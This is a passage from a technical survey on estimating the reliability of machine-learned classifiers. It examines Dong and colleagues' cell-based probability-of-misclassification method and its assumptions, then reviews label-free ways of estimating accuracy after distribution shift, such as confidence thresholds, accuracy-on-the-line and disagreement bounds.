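where E stands for an estimated value and Var for its variance. For an upper bound at 97.5% confidence, they treat the total as normally distributed and add 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the whole assessment takes about 42 minutes.

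### One label for a whole cell

Counting the errors in a cell requires the correct label for every random point in it. To assign these labels, Dong and colleagues rely on r-separation, which Yang and colleagues observed in image collections in 2020. A collection is r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. If a cell reaches less than r from its centre in each direction, any two inputs in it are less than 2r apart, so they must have the same label. In the collections Yang and colleagues examined, r was three to seven times as large as the alterations that robustness researchers usually test.

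In the game, the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide. This distance comes from a sample, though, and more points can reduce it but never increase it. If the regions of the two classes touch, the distance will approach zero as points are added, and some cells will contain both classes however small the cells are.

Photographs can violate the property too. A clear "30" and a clear "80" differ by nearly the full range of brightness in some pixels, but in thick fog the difference may be a few per cent, and under snow it may disappear. The property is therefore least likely to hold for the images that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. A wrong label can also make the estimate of r almost zero, if it gives two nearly identical images different labels.

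How a cell gets its label depends on the data in it:

- A normal cell contains labelled points that agree, and their label applies to the whole cell.
- An empty cell contains no labelled points. The classifier answers random points in it, and the majority answer becomes the label.
- A boundary cell contains points with different labels, and its error rate counts as 100%.

The rule for boundary cells is conservative, but it has no effect at first. The assessor makes the cells narrower than the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so no cell can contain two labels until new data arrive.

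The rule for empty cells uses the classifier as its own oracle. With two classes, if the classifier is wrong on 10% of a cell, the vote gives the right label and the assessor records an error rate of 10%. She also records 10% if the classifier is wrong on 90% of the cell, because the vote then gives the wrong label. If the classifier is wrong everywhere in the cell, she records an error rate of zero.

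### What the method assumes

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions. Most of them replace something the assessor can't observe.

| Assumption | Stands in for |
|---|---|
| 1. Some distance r separates the classes, and the existing data are enough to estimate it | Oracle |
| 2. The dataset follows the operational profile | Density |
| 3. All inputs in a cell smaller than r have the same label | Oracle |
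| 4. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | Oracle |
| 5. Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Density |
| 6. The estimated shares and error rates of all cells are independent | Independence |
| 7. For images, the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty, so errors in the individual estimates are negligible | Density (and exact error rates) |

They concede that several of these may fail. They suggest detecting regions where the classifier does worse than random guessing, or paying people to label them. But detecting these regions is the problem the assessor started with, because a region where the classifier is consistently wrong looks the same as one where it is consistently right.

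They also admit that independence is hard to justify. With a bandwidth of 0.2, one observed point raises the estimated density in nearly 8,000 cells within that distance, so errors in the shares of neighbouring cells are positively correlated. The variance formula omits this correlation, so the variance it gives is too low.

### Why the estimate is below the test error

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the game and to two more artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense. The dense one has 500 by 500 cells.

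| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Average cell error, unweighted | Estimated pmi | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.05% | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.4891% | 0.4899% |
| Sparse | 0.37% | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.8290% | 0.8319% |
| Dense | 0.04% | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.5249% | 0.5252% |

In the main example, the estimated pmi is little more than a quarter of the test error. Dong and colleagues say this is because classifiers of points in a square are much more robust than image classifiers, so the average cell has a low error rate. The profile then raises the estimate somewhat, because the errors tend to lie near the middle of the square, where points are common.

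This can't be the full explanation. If the test points come from the game's distribution, the test error and the pmi both measure the probability of a wrong answer on the next point. They should agree if the labels and shares are correct, whether or not the classifier is robust. Sampling variation is also unlikely to be the cause unless the test set was very small. Even with 1,000 test points, 18 errors would imply a true error rate above about 1.1%.

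The majority vote could produce a gap of this size. Suppose points are spread evenly over the square, the true boundary between the classes is a vertical line at 0.500, and the classifier puts it at 0.518. The classifier gets the strip between the two lines wrong, so its pmi is 1.8%. The strip is four and a half columns of cells wide. If these cells are empty, the assessor uses the vote and counts the four full columns as correct. She finds errors only in the column that the classifier's line cuts in half, and estimates a pmi of 0.2%. She would also estimate 0.2% if the classifier had put the line at 0.718, which would give it a pmi of 21.8%.

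Labelled points would correct some of these cells, but 5,000 points could fall in at most 8% of the 62,500 cells. The points in the main example also seem to be the training set, on which the classifier is 99.95% accurate, so it is least likely to be wrong in the cells that contain them.

The bandwidth of 0.2 also affects the result. It is 50 times the width of a cell and a fifth of the width of the square, so the estimated density can't follow any narrow concentration of points. The estimate is an average of bumps, each with a height of 1/(2π × 0.2²), or about 4, at its centre. It therefore can't exceed about 4 anywhere, compared with 1 for an even spread. With an average cell error of 0.298%, the estimated pmi couldn't have been higher than about 1.2%, even if every observed point had been in the same place. Bumps near the edges also put part of their probability outside the square. For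 evenly spread points, this loses about 29% of the total unless the assessor rescales the shares.

The other two datasets suggest that the labels matter more. Dong and colleagues describe the sparse dataset's profile as relatively flat, and smoothing changes a flat profile very little. A test error of 8% should then mean that the classifier is wrong on roughly 8% of the square, but the average cell error is 0.8%. In the dense dataset, where more cells contain labelled points, the test error is only 1.5 times the estimated pmi. One would expect this pattern if the empty cells contain errors that the estimate misses, although three datasets are too few to prove it. In this game, the assessor could check directly by labelling a random sample of the empty cells correctly and seeing how much the estimate rises.

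### The published upper bounds

The published upper bounds are extremely close to the estimates. They match the mean plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. For the main example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, whose square root is 0.002, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88% instead of the published 0.49%. For the other two datasets, it gives about 1.56% and 0.80%. The published figures are the same in Zhao and colleagues' paper and in Dong and colleagues' accepted manuscript.

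The mistake may be in the column heading rather than the bounds. Since Var(eᵢ) is at most eᵢ/(n − 1), the part of the variance that comes from testing within cells can't exceed the largest cell share times the pmi, divided by n − 1. That share is at most 4 × 0.000016, so even with two test points per cell, this part is at most 0.0000003, less than a tenth of the listed variance. The terms for uncertainty in the profile are smaller still. The listed figures are therefore more plausible as standard errors, and if that is what they are, the bounds follow from the formula.

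On either reading, the bound for the main example is far below the test error of 1.8%. The bound accounts for random variation in the estimates, but not for wrong cell labels or a profile that is too smooth.

### From cells to images

An image has far too many cells to check. Even if eight numbers were enough to describe it, dividing each into 250 intervals would give 250⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ cells. At 0.04 seconds each, testing them would take about 19 billion years.

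Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images with a variational autoencoder, to 8 numbers for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 16 for the photographs in CIFAR-10. They estimate the density in this smaller space. They then turn each compressed image back into pixels and test the classifier in a small region around it, adding random noise to every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise changes a pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Since they can't afford to test every region, they pick k of them at random and calculate

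pmi ≈ Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is now the estimated density at the centre of the region.

Errors within a region can be so rare that random sampling is unlikely to find one. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2019. The program starts with random points in the region and ranks them by how close the classifier is to a wrong answer. It keeps the closest 10%, generates new points at least as close to an error, and again keeps the closest 10%. Each round narrows sampling to a part of the region with one-tenth the probability of the previous part. If half the points are misclassified after six rounds, the error rate is about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 points per round, this takes several thousand points plus the steps needed to generate new ones, whereas simple sampling would need about two million points to find one error.

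Around one MNIST image, the method estimated an error rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A formal verification program, which tries to prove that a region contains no errors, could not confirm robustness for this region or the three others compared. Two of those had estimated error rates below 10⁻²¹, while in the third the classifier got 42% of the random points wrong. A probability is therefore more useful here than a yes or no. But the difference between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²¹ has no practical effect on the pmi, which depends almost entirely on the regions where the classifier is often wrong. One region in 10,000 with the wrong label would affect the pmi far more than any precision gained from rare-event sampling.

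### Results for images and vehicles

Dong and colleagues compared classifiers trained in the usual way with ones given adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause errors. They tested 70,000 regions for each digit classifier and 25,000 for each photograph classifier.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, usual training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
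| CIFAR-10, usual training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The first digit classifier got 2.35% of real test images wrong, about 50 times its estimated pmi of 0.047%, so the estimate is hard to believe. Since 60,000 of MNIST's 70,000 images are training images, most of the regions may surround images the classifier had learned from. That would lower the estimate, but not enough to explain the gap. The error rate on the training images was 0.51%, so the average over all 70,000 would still be about 0.77%.

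A larger problem is that the image version appears to count the profile twice. In the square, the cells cover the space evenly, so each cell needs a weight to reflect how common its points are. The image regions surround recorded images, which already follow the profile under the second assumption. Common kinds of image therefore have more regions, and the density also gives each of those regions a higher weight.

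The road-sign example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the three conditions take up equal volumes in the compressed space, so their densities are proportional to their shares of 80%, 18% and 2%. Weighting a representative sample by density gives the conditions effective shares of about 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.06%. An unweighted average would have given the correct pmi of 0.66%, but the weighted estimate is 0.16%, because snow almost disappears from the calculation. For the ordinary MNIST classifier, Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average was higher than the test error, so weighting reduced the estimate by a factor of about 50 or more.

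Uneven weights also make the uncertainty larger than the variance formula indicates, because the formula divides by k − 1 even if a few regions dominate the estimate. Suppose the assessor tests 1,000 regions, and ten of them each have 1,000 times the weight of any of the other 990. By the formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 regions are equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones, so the calculated standard error could be too small by a factor of nine.

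Adversarial training nearly doubled the photograph classifier's test error but reduced its estimated pmi by more than two thirds, so which of the two classifiers ranks higher depends on the measure. An assessor choosing between them has to decide whether inputs in use will look more like the test photographs or like reconstructed photographs with noise in every pixel. For an ordinary camera in good light, the test photographs seem the better guide.

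Dong and colleagues also tried the method on robots. In a simulation, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They compressed its camera images to eight numbers and tested regions that allowed changes of up to 0.06 per pixel. Adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi, but the detector's average precision (a score that is 1 for a perfect detector) fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images. To simplify the estimate of r, they removed images with more than one labelled object, so the result doesn't cover scenes where, for example, a pipe and a barrel appear together.

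A ground vehicle had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign in a physical test area. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that this loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and harm reliability. They present the pmi estimates for both vehicles only as curves, which level off as more regions are tested. More sampling would therefore change the estimates little, but the curves can level off even when the labels or the profile are wrong.

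A further trial used CORONET, a decision tree that predicts from 11 measurements how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 simple random samples, which supports the rare-event sampling. But the estimated pmi also rose as the regions grew, so it depends partly on a radius that the assessor chooses, whereas a reliability figure should describe the classifier and its use.

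### How far robustness extends a label

Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original one, and summarise their view as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL stands for deep learning. This works if the original label is right, the region around each original case has only one right answer, and future inputs fall in regions like the ones tested. A classifier that is right at the centre of a region and robust throughout it is then right on every input in that region.

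For photographs, the regions cover very little of what a camera will record. If a sign moves by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of a black numeral can change by most of the brightness range. The new image lies far outside a region that allows changes of 0.1, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Testing a million noisy copies of the original shows how the classifier responds to that noise, but gives little evidence of how it will classify the shifted image. The copies are also not independent tests of the profile, because they all show the same sign on the same road in the same kind of weather.

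Dong and colleagues acknowledge that variations such as lighting may not be uniformly distributed, and suggest replacing random noise with a distribution of natural changes. An assessor could move, dim or blur the sign in proportions measured on the road. This would make the added tests more relevant, but she would need to estimate those proportions. She would also need to check that each change did not alter the correct label, because a modest blur may leave an 80 readable in one image and make it look like a possible 30 in another.

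Other researchers keep the weighted sum but form the groups differently. Work on obstacle detection for driverless freight trains analyses the trained network to derive classes of equivalent images, then uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability. HIP-LLM, the language-model method described earlier, uses types of task instead of cells and takes the right answers from existing test sets. This avoids the majority vote, but the method can't extend a known answer to an unsolved question.

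For the game in the unit square, simple random sampling is as rigorous as the cell method and needs weaker assumptions, although Dong and colleagues doubt that any method for machine-learned software can achieve this. If an assessor draws 3,000 new points from the game's distribution and labels them correctly, her estimate of a true error rate of 1.8% will typically be within half a percentage point. She needs no cells, density estimate or minimum distance between classes. The cell method would be worth its extra assumptions only where labels are too expensive for such a sample, but she would then have few labels to check those assumptions.

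## Estimating accuracy after the inputs have changed

An assessor often has good test results for one hospital, country or season and needs an error rate for another. She can collect plenty of inputs from the new setting, but nobody has labelled them. Whether she can learn anything about the new error rate from the old labels depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Inputs x and their right answers y have a joint distribution, which splits in two ways:

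p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

The first product describes how often each input occurs and how probable each class is for that input. The second describes how common each class is and how inputs are distributed within it.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), how often each input occurs | p(y \| x), the answer for a given input | Drivers use the car more at night |
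| Label shift | p(y), the share of each class | p(x \| y), what each class looks like | An epidemic brings in more patients with pneumonia |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x), in a way that new class shares don't explain | Possibly nothing, possibly p(x) | A road authority gives an old sign a new meaning |

By these definitions, the swapped digits that Guerriero and colleagues called label shift were a concept shift.

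*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a cough to show why the first two kinds need different treatment. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 5% of people without it do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 1.6% of those who cough have it. If an epidemic raises the share to 5%, about 46% of those who cough have it, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. An assessor who assumed covariate shift would keep using the 1.6%.

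Lipton and colleagues suggest assuming label shift when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the class. This is only a rough guide. A sign causes its photograph, but when snow becomes more common, photographs of every class of sign change, so label shift is the wrong assumption. Covariate shift is more plausible because a given snowy image still shows the same sign.

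### Two worlds with the same data

No method can estimate the new error rate without some assumption about the shift. Suppose two cases have the same classifier, old labelled data and distribution of new inputs, but the classifier is right about every new input in one case and wrong about every new input in the other. A method that has only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs cannot tell which case it is in.

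An estimation method receives the same information in both worlds, so it produces the same estimate e. The estimate is off by e in world A, where the true error rate is 0, and by 1 − e in world B, where the true error rate is 1. These two errors add to 1, so in at least one world the estimate is off by 50 percentage points or more. If the method uses random numbers, the same argument applies to its average error. Collecting more old labels or more new inputs doesn't help, because they would be the same in both worlds.

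Accuracy can also be impossible to determine in ordinary cases. Suppose 10% of the new images show snow-covered signs of a type missing from the old data, and the classifier reads them all as "30". They could all be 30s or all be 80s. If the classifier gets 1% of the other images wrong, its overall error rate is 0.9% in the first case and 10.9% in the second, so any single estimate is off by at least five percentage points in one of them.

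Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that if nothing is assumed about the classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine its accuracy only when the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y | x) for the new inputs. An assessor who knew this p(y | x) would also know the best possible classifier for the new data.

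The same ambiguity affects training. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner has to choose between two features. No amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can show which one to use, because the case where the first feature is right and the case where the second is right differ only in the new labels. The problem remains if the classifier can output a set of possible classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a rule that uses no new labels produces the same sets in both cases, however precisely it estimates the distribution of the new inputs. To include the right class often enough in both, it has to produce larger and less useful sets.

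### Weighting the old results

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still right for the same inputs, so the assessor can estimate accuracy with the importance weights described earlier, provided the old data cover the new inputs.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an assessor wrongly assumes covariate shift. The classifier predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will leave. In one simulation, more subscribers were inactive. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for a random half of subscribers. Both changes put more zeros in the data, but only the first meant more subscribers were about to leave.

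They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old label. Optimal transport suits a recording fault because it assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in estimating the classifier's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

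| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of their activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the change it assumes, but worse than making no correction for the other change. When both changes occurred, making no correction was better than using either method. Leest and colleagues propose logging which data-processing steps failed, so that an assessor can reproduce the fault on old labelled records and then weight those records. This generally improved the estimates, but the faults were simulated, and the method can only reproduce faults that appear in the logs.

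### Correcting for new class shares

Under label shift, the classifier detects the same share of each class as before, because the members of each class look the same as before. The assessor can therefore estimate the new proportion of each class from the classifier's answers.

Suppose a tumour classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of tumours, and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy scans. In the old data, 10% of scans showed a tumour, so its accuracy was 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 95% = 93.5%. It flagged 12.5% of the scans. At a new hospital it flags 35%. If θ is the share of scans there with a tumour, then

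0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.35,

which gives θ = 0.30/0.75 = 40%. The accuracy is now 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 95% = 89%.

With more than two classes, the assessor solves one such equation for each possible answer. Lipton and colleagues write them as

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where q(ŷ) is the share of new inputs that receive the answer ŷ, p(ŷ | y) is how often the old members of class y received it, and q(y) is the unknown new share of that class. The table of the values p(ŷ | y) is the confusion matrix. Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the new data also occurs in the old, and that the equations have a unique solution. The classifier itself can be inaccurate or badly calibrated.

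A poor classifier still makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 new scans, the flagged share of 35% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error for the share of tumours is that figure divided by 0.75, the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which gives 2 points. If those two rates were 55% and 45%, it would be about 16 points. Errors in the old rates also affect the estimate. If the old data contained only 100 tumours, the true detection rate could easily be 76% instead of 80%, and the accuracy at the new hospital would then be 87%.

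The correction can also change the estimated share a lot when a class is rare. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and suddenly flags 5% of patients in January. They suspect the real share is higher. If the classifier detects 60% of cases and raises false alarms on 0.04% of healthy patients, the equation gives a share of 8.3%.

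*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with an older one based on maximum likelihood, which treats the classifier's probabilities as if they were true. The older method adjusts each probability to the current estimate of the class shares, averages the results to get new shares, and repeats. In the tumour example, 64% of flagged scans and 2.3% of the others had a tumour in the old data. Starting from the old share of 10%, the estimates rise to 23.9%, 33.2% and 37.3%, approaching 40%. The two methods agree when the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers. Detailed probabilities can make the older method more precise, but only if they are accurate.

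### Other explanations for the same alarms

The first of those successive estimates, 23.9%, would be correct if the meaning of each answer stayed fixed, so that 64% of flagged scans and 2.3% of the others still had a tumour. This is a simple form of covariate shift, with the classifier's answer as the only input. The new accuracy would then be 85.9% instead of 89%. Garg and colleagues likewise prove, using two bell curves, that a method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift gives a wrong one under label shift, and that the data do not show which shift has occurred.

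A concept shift could also have produced the 35%. Suppose the new hospital's scanner leaves marks on some healthy scans that look like tumours, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. If 10% of patients still have a tumour, the classifier flags 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 30% = 35% of the scans.

| What happened | Scans flagged | Scans with a tumour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients have tumours (label shift) | 35% | 40% | 89.0% |
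| More scans look suspicious, and each answer means what it did (covariate shift) | 35% | 23.9% | 85.9% |
| Healthy scans now resemble tumours (concept shift) | 35% | 10% | 71.0% |

An assessor who applied the label-shift correction in the last case would report 89% and be wrong by 18 points. Lipton and colleagues also offer a test for label shift that compares the classifier's answers on old and new inputs, which is much easier than comparing whole images. The test would report a shift in all three cases, because it assumes label shift and only checks whether the class shares have changed.

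Labeling 100 randomly chosen new scans would reveal the concept shift, since the measured accuracy would usually be within about nine points of 71%. Distinguishing 89% from 85.9% would take closer to a thousand labels.

### Confidence thresholds

Several methods estimate accuracy from the probabilities a classifier assigns to its answers. The simplest averages them, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Networks often remain confident about unfamiliar inputs, which makes this estimate too high.

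Garg and colleagues instead use a confidence cut-off to estimate the error rate, a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of the old images wrong. They find the confidence level below which 6% of the old images fall, say 71%. If 15% of the new images fall below 71%, they estimate the new error rate at 15%. The method uses only the order of the confidence values and one cut-off, so the values don't have to be accurate probabilities.

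They compared it with average confidence and with a method that trains a second network and estimates the error rate as the share of new images on which the two networks disagree. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. For the confidence methods, they first rescaled the probabilities to fit the old data. Their best version measures confidence by negative entropy, which is highest when one class has all the probability.

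| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 13 broad categories, new kinds of member | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| 26 categories of objects, new kinds of member | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the new images came from the same broad categories but showed subcategories missing from the training data, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. The threshold was still better than the alternatives, but an estimate that is typically 18 points off is of little use. Even the best result, an error of 0.8 points, is too coarse for a very reliable classifier, since it is larger than the road-sign classifier's pmi of 0.66%.

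Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the threshold estimates accuracy exactly. The classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the class and another that usually does. It makes errors when the second feature indicates the wrong class and the first is too weak to outweigh it. About half the inputs below the threshold are classified correctly, but an equal number of errors lie above it. If inputs with a misleading second feature become more common, both numbers grow in proportion and the estimate stays correct. If fewer of the new inputs have a strong first feature, the two numbers can become unequal, and the method then overestimates the accuracy.

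### Accuracy on the line

Other methods compare many classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of a wide range of models on old data against their accuracy on new data. For variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, the points lay close to a straight line. A developer could then expect a model that did better than another on the old test set to do better on the new data too.

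The position of the line depends on the new data, so fitting it to measured accuracies requires new labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, first on old inputs and then on new ones. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An assessor can therefore fit the line to the agreement figures and use it, with her classifier's accuracy on the old inputs, to estimate its accuracy on the new ones.

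The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. For ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, Baek and colleagues report a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 for agreement. An accuracy of 80% on the original test set transforms to 0.842, and 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which converts back to 70.7%. The line fitted to real accuracies, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 68.7%. The estimate made without labels is therefore two points too high, which is consistent with the average error of at most two points that they report where the linear relationship holds.

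The fit for agreement also helps show whether the line can be trusted for accuracy. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, old accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in new accuracy, and the fit for agreement was similarly poor (23%). An assessor would have seen the poor fit for agreement without labels and known not to trust the line. This check depends on the two fits being poor together, a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed across more than 20 benchmarks but did not prove. Agreement can also be mistaken for accuracy when networks share errors, as happened with Guerriero's majority vote of three networks.

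The evidence for accuracy on the line is broad, but it comes from a limited number of public datasets. Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, including Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. They counted the wildlife photographs as following the pattern, but Baek and colleagues measured a fit of only 74% on those photographs and classed it as weak.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. Wrong labels in the training data and features irrelevant to the class are enough to cause this. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm while those features stay the same but causes errors once they vary. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower limit on the error rate on new data under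 such conditions. These conditions are plausible, since wrong labels are common even in well-known datasets.

Someone choosing between classifiers can reasonably expect the line to hold if the new data resemble one of the benchmarks where it held. The line is weaker support for a reliability figure, because classifiers can fall exactly on it and still be far less accurate on the new data than on the old.

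### Bounds from disagreement

A bound that holds is more useful for a safety claim than an estimate that is right on average. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that earlier estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy falls. They looked for an upper bound on the error rate instead.

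One method is to train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the critic succeeds, there is a plausible way of labelling the new inputs under which the original classifier does badly. If no critic can do this, the original classifier could have a high error rate on the new inputs only if their true labels followed some complicated rule.

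The argument starts from an identity. The new error rate equals the old error rate plus the change in how often the classifier disagrees with the true labels. Nobody can observe that change, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the change in disagreement with the critic. With probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ old error + (D_new − D_old) + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)],

where D_new and D_old are the shares of new and old inputs on which the classifier and the critic disagree, n is the number of old labelled inputs and m the number of new ones. The last term allows for sampling error.

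Suppose the old error rate is 6%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of old inputs and 15% of new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 5%, the bound is 6% + 13% + 2.7%, or about 22%. The true error rate may be much lower. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held in nearly all their tests on image collections, including some where accuracy fell by 70 points. The few exceptions they report involved one type of learned features.

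The bound is not suited to very small error rates. To reduce the sampling term alone to 0.1 points, an assessor would need about 7.5 million old labelled inputs and as many new inputs. The bound also can't detect a pure concept shift. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones and only their labels have changed, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both. The middle term is then about zero, and the bound stays near the old error rate even if every new answer is wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that no bound is possible without assumptions, and the "almost" in their paper's title refers to the assumption behind this bound.

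### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved on the confidence threshold for some kinds of data. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve label-free scores on four image benchmarks. The threshold did well on CIFAR-10 and on artificially corrupted ImageNet images, but less well for some networks on bird species and on images with simulated three-dimensional changes. Scores that also measured how evenly the answers were spread over the classes generally did better.

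Deng and colleagues rated each score by its correlation with true accuracy. Even a score that correlates perfectly with accuracy isn't itself an accuracy percentage, so an assessor needs some labelled datasets to convert it into one. Rewarding an even spread of predictions across classes can also mislead under label shift. If nearly all the new images belong to one class, a perfect classifier will put nearly all of them in that class and receive a low score for spread. Deng and colleagues found that the combined scores worked under moderate class imbalance but could fail when it was severe.

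Imbalance can cause errors in confidence methods in another way. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 97% on a common class, but an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 78% on a rare class. If the rare class makes up 10% of the old data, average confidence and accuracy are both 95.1%, so the classifier looks well calibrated. If the rare class rises to half of the new data, average confidence falls to 79.5% but accuracy only to 87.5%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each class. They report that their program, MOVAL, reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. The method still assumes that the correction learned for each class on old data fits the new data.

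Another approach compares the classifier with other models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine a classifier's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on very varied data, and measure how closely the classifier agrees with the mixture. They report substantial improvements over earlier methods. The foundation model was probably trained on different images from the classifier, which should reduce the number of shared errors, but the method still counts any that remain as correct answers. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, instead train a program on the records of many reference models to predict how a new model's accuracy will change. Their method assumes that the new model will respond to a shift much as the reference models did, in place of an assumption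 about the data.

It is easier to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a stated margin than to estimate accuracy itself. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use signals such as the classifier's confidence to predict how likely each answer is to be right, then compare the average probabilities for old and new data. Their test labels a classifier suitable only if there is strong evidence that its accuracy hasn't fallen by more than the margin. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". On satellite images, the test detected every fall of more than three percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the predicted probabilities can't be trusted on new data without assumptions, and suggest widening the margin and regularly checking some labels.

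Results outside ordinary photographs are less encouraging. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that average confidence tends to overestimate the performance of radar detectors when the background echoes change. The paper's own method compares the detector's output probabilities with the class shares in the training data, and it beat the alternatives on a public set of radar measurements. But because the method uses those shares as its reference, a real increase in the number of targets could look like a decline in performance.

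Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studied networks that classify the members of a graph, such as the users in a social network. He showed that correcting their confidence after a shift depends on knowing one number, their accuracy on the shifted data. When his method used standard estimates of this accuracy, made without labels, it halved the calibration error on artificial shifts but was unreliable across five real datasets. A single correction chosen using the true labels worked on all five, so the accuracy estimates caused the failure.

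### A second test set for ImageNet

Even with new labels, it can be hard to say why accuracy has fallen. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the ImageNetV2 test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original set. Networks that did better on the original set led by even more on the new one, an instance of accuracy on the line. If the drop had come from developers tuning their networks to the original set, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder.

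Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent this by matching the old and new images on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who said an image showed its supposed class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching on a share measured with few workers introduces a bias.

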